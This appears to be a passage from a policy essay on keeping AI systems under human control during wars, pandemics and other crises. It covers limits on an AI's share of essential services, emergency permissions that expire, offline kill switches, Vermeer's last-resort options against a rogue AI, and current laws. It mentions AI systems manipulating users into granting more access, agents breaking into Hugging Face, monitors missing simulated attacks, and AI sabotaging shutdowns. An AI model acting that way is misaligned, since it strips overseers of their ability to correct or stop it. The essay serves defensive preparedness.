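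Adding a second developer helps little if one system still controls nearly everything. A sensible limit on a system's share of an essential service is the amount that other systems and people could take over in time. Suppose a region needs 1,000 lorryloads of food a day. Planners working on paper can schedule 300, and a second AI system can schedule 300 more than it already does. The first system should then schedule no more than 600. If both AI systems failed together, only the 300 loads scheduled on paper would arrive, so a cautious government would also store food or train more planners.

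The limit reduces efficiency, because the best system gets less of the work. Small exceptions can also gradually weaken it. Stix and colleagues warn that future AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access, so the people who can raise the limit should not depend on the system's advice. Few companies seem ready to manage this. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms already using AI reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. An engineer can test the limit by logging in to a safe copy of the system's account and trying to exceed it.

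### Emergency authority that runs out

Officials will sometimes have good reasons to give AI more authority in a crisis, and they will be tired and frightened when they decide. They can make most of the decision beforehand. The power company with the maintenance agent might adopt rules like these:

| Emergency permission | Who may grant it | Lapses after | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one infected computer | Granted in advance | Each use ends after 2 hours | An engineer reconnects it or keeps it off |
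| Change control-room software without approval | Two duty engineers | 12 hours | Changes wait for approval again |
| Operate switches in one district | Chief engineer and the regulator's duty officer | 24 hours | Crews work the switches by hand |
| Delete backups, edit its own logs or change its own permissions | Nobody | – | – |

The company grants the narrowest permission in advance because an attacker could spread while the agent waited for approval. The broader permissions take longer to get because they would be more useful to an AI system that turned against its operators.

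The extra permission should depend on a digital pass that expires at a set time. The agent should then return to its ordinary permissions instead of switching off. If it switched off, an official who was too sick to renew the pass could cause a blackout. The company can check that this works by moving the clock forward on a test copy.

An expiry date on the emergency use of an AI system does little if renewal becomes routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. Under US law, such an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed this one for more than four decades. Each renewal for an AI system could therefore require a written reason why people still can't do the work themselves, and approval from someone more senior than the previous approver.

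### A shutdown that works without the network

Large AI systems run on many computers at once, so switching off one machine does not stop them (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good default for a crisis because staff must pause the activity even if they are unsure whether the alarm is real. However, somebody still has to receive the alert, and a hospital could not keep pausing everything.

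The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the login details an agent needs. This would stop many agents quickly, but it might not work after an attack that destroys the login servers. A company using agents would then need another way to send the shutdown order to someone who can physically cut the right link. It could use satellite phones or radio, with code words on paper so that staff can recognise a genuine order. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* similarly recommends authenticated analogue channels. The right cable also needs a label, and someone has to be on site to cut it. Covering one post day and night takes about five employees, which is probably the largest cost.

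An opinion article in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that compulsory off switches would endanger banks, power grids and water systems, because attackers would try to use the switches. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access the next year. The article's argument is a good one against a remote switch that can stop every customer's AI at once. It is much weaker against a local circuit breaker, which a foreign hacker can't reach, though a forged radio message could still trick someone into using it.

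The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence. A chip cut off from the licensing service would stop working when its licence expired. That would help against an AI system that had seized an isolated data centre, but a long network failure could also shut down a hospital's AI system that was still under human control. Shorter licences would stop the seized data centre sooner but make the hospital shutdown more likely.

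An off switch is also useful only if someone notices the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Europe report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of many resources before anyone detects it.

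A company can test the whole chain a few times a year by disconnecting its main network, sending a shutdown order for one system, and timing how long the system stays active.

### Vermeer's last resorts

If local shutdowns fail, the remaining options are much worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three methods the United States might try alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity.

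A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. The pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large computing centres may have similar protection. The explosions might also wreck the power grid that people need to fight back, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war.

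Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies, but the internet has no central switch. The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, relies on root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If the US government shut these servers down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The largest network operators could instead stop telling other networks how to reach them, but many of these companies are outside the US government's control. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

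Vermeer considers specialised AI tools relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. Tight human control might leave this hunter tool too weak to win, but giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too. The hunter tool's main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power.

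An external crisis would make these options even worse. During a war, nuclear explosions in space would look even more like an attack. In a pandemic, an internet shutdown would cut off engineers who are working from home to supervise essential services. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and thinks they would probably be better when people know where the AI is running. His findings are a reason to prepare local shutdowns and international agreements early, because there is no reliable fallback if they fail.

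In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a related distinction between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. He argues that for the impossible cases, the useful spending is on restricting beforehand what an AI system could attack.

### Taking the permissions back

When the crisis ends, the power company should restore the permissions its agent had before. This is easier if somebody saved a list of them offline, where the agent couldn't edit it. Anyone who wants to keep an emergency permission should have to apply for it as if the agent had never had it.

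Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what the agent did with it. An agent that was allowed to create accounts for three weeks may have left some behind, along with scheduled tasks and changes to other software. Engineers need to search for these and rebuild the most important systems from copies made before the emergency. That could take months, when staff will want a rest. The employees who used to do the agent's work may also have left the company, in which case the temporary permission becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

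Canada's Emergencies Act is a useful model because it requires a review. The government must start an inquiry within 60 days after an emergency ends, and the findings must reach Parliament within 360 days. After the government used the act against protesters in February 2022, a judge led a public inquiry that reported a year later. For AI, an outside auditor could compare the current permissions with the saved list and publish how many emergency permissions remain after 90 days.

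### What the law requires in late 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train the largest AI models. The biggest of these must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades control and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All the companies covered must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In a crisis 15 days is a long time, since most victims of the mass computer failures described earlier had restored essential services by then.

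The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Stix and colleagues note that the code counts loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce, and that its definition of loss of control can include cases where people later regain control. Signatories also agree to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

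China's national emergency plan is the clearest about AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Britain's government has instead classed AI as a long-term "chronic" risk, separate from sudden emergencies.

None of these three sets of rules specifically requires anyone to prepare for how AI systems already in service would behave during an unrelated war or pandemic, though a developer could include such a scenario in its risk assessment under the Californian or European rules. China's list includes both AI incidents and epidemics but doesn't specifically require planning for both at once. The Californian law and the European code also mainly bind developers, whereas the power companies and hospitals that use AI control most of the relevant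 measures, such as training staff and limiting what the systems are allowed to do.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their most expensive models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to Lieu's office. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to suspend or shut down a model after a serious incident, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, and a company's appeal would not delay the order. Fines for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

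In writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But the bill would not require hospitals or power companies to maintain such a backup, so the secretary might have the authority to order a shutdown that would do too much harm to carry out. Lieu defends the bill's graduated steps by arguing, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remained unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

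### Leaving AI on or switching it off

Even with good rules, it can be hard to decide whether to switch a system off. Suppose that in a pandemic, an AI system that assigns hospital beds saves 20 more lives a day than assigning them by hand would. It starts behaving oddly, and an investigation will take ten days. Switching it off during the investigation would lead to 200 more deaths. Leaving it on would lead to 50,000 if the system is really defecting. With these invented numbers, switching it off saves lives on average if the chance of defection is above 0.4 percent.

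The first argument for leaving it on is that that calculation is weak. The 200 deaths are fairly predictable, while the 50,000 come from a scenario that has never happened. With a large enough imagined disaster, almost any odd result would justify a shutdown, and most odd results have ordinary causes. A hospital that had one such scare a month and switched off each time would lose 2,400 lives a year. According to Chatham House, when the WannaCry ransomware spread through British hospitals in May 2017, some hospital trusts turned off their own systems as a precaution because they hadn't received central advice early enough. In a war or cyberattack, switching off AI might also remove the best available defence.

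The case for switching the system off is that waiting can make it permanently impossible to do so. The longer staff rely on the system, the less able they are to work without it, and the more access officials will want to give it. Officials also see the deaths from a shutdown immediately, while a shrinking safety margin harms no one until it runs out, so they will tend to wait too long even if they mean to be careful. A patient, disloyal system would also have most reason to act during a crisis, so evidence too weak to act on in normal times might justify a shutdown.

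Preparation can make a shutdown less harmful. If practised staff could assign beds nearly as well as the system, so that a shutdown caused 4 deaths a day instead of 20, the break-even chance of defection would fall from 0.4 to 0.08 percent. Twelve false alarms a year would cause 480 deaths instead of 2,400. The hospital could also let the system keep suggesting beds while a nurse makes each assignment, or return to an earlier version if that version doesn't have the same fault.

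In a crisis, the best default is probably to let AI systems keep doing their peacetime work, refuse them any new authority that people couldn't take back, and quickly restrict any system when there is specific evidence against it. This leaves some risk from systems that hide such evidence well. But a government that has neglected its manual alternatives would have to accept more risk, or more deaths, whatever it chose.

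### Crises that lead to stronger institutions

Crises can also improve people's ability to control AI afterwards. Chatham House argues that governments have reached a deadlock over international AI rules and that only a major AI-related crisis is likely to break it. It cites the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to binding nuclear safety agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked.

The 2008 financial crisis led to lasting reforms, including the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. All the major economies suffered at once, experts broadly understood the cause, and the necessary institutions already existed. But poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the rules affected some of them.

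WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day before an independent researcher stopped it by buying a domain name. It cost the British health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but the attack led to little international regulation because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

COVID-19 did far more harm than the 2008 financial crisis but led to much weaker international reform. Governments disputed the origin of the virus, expert advice became a political issue, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything. So the size of a crisis doesn't determine whether institutions improve. Chatham House expects the best results when a crisis harms all the major powers, its cause is clear, and trusted experts and working institutions already exist.

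Three cases chosen for their differences can't establish a general rule, but the comparison is useful for assessing the crisis claim because a crisis that AI didn't cause would often meet these conditions poorly. After a war or pandemic, public attention would go to the enemy or the virus. If AI systems had behaved well, few people would ask how much extra authority they had received. If one had misbehaved, officials might argue for years over the cause.

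People are more likely to be able to stop AI systems in a crisis if governments agree on procedures beforehand. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, which wouldn't need a new treaty. A country could also write into its pandemic and war plans that any inquiry afterwards must examine what its AI systems did and which permissions they still have, even if nobody has noticed anything wrong.
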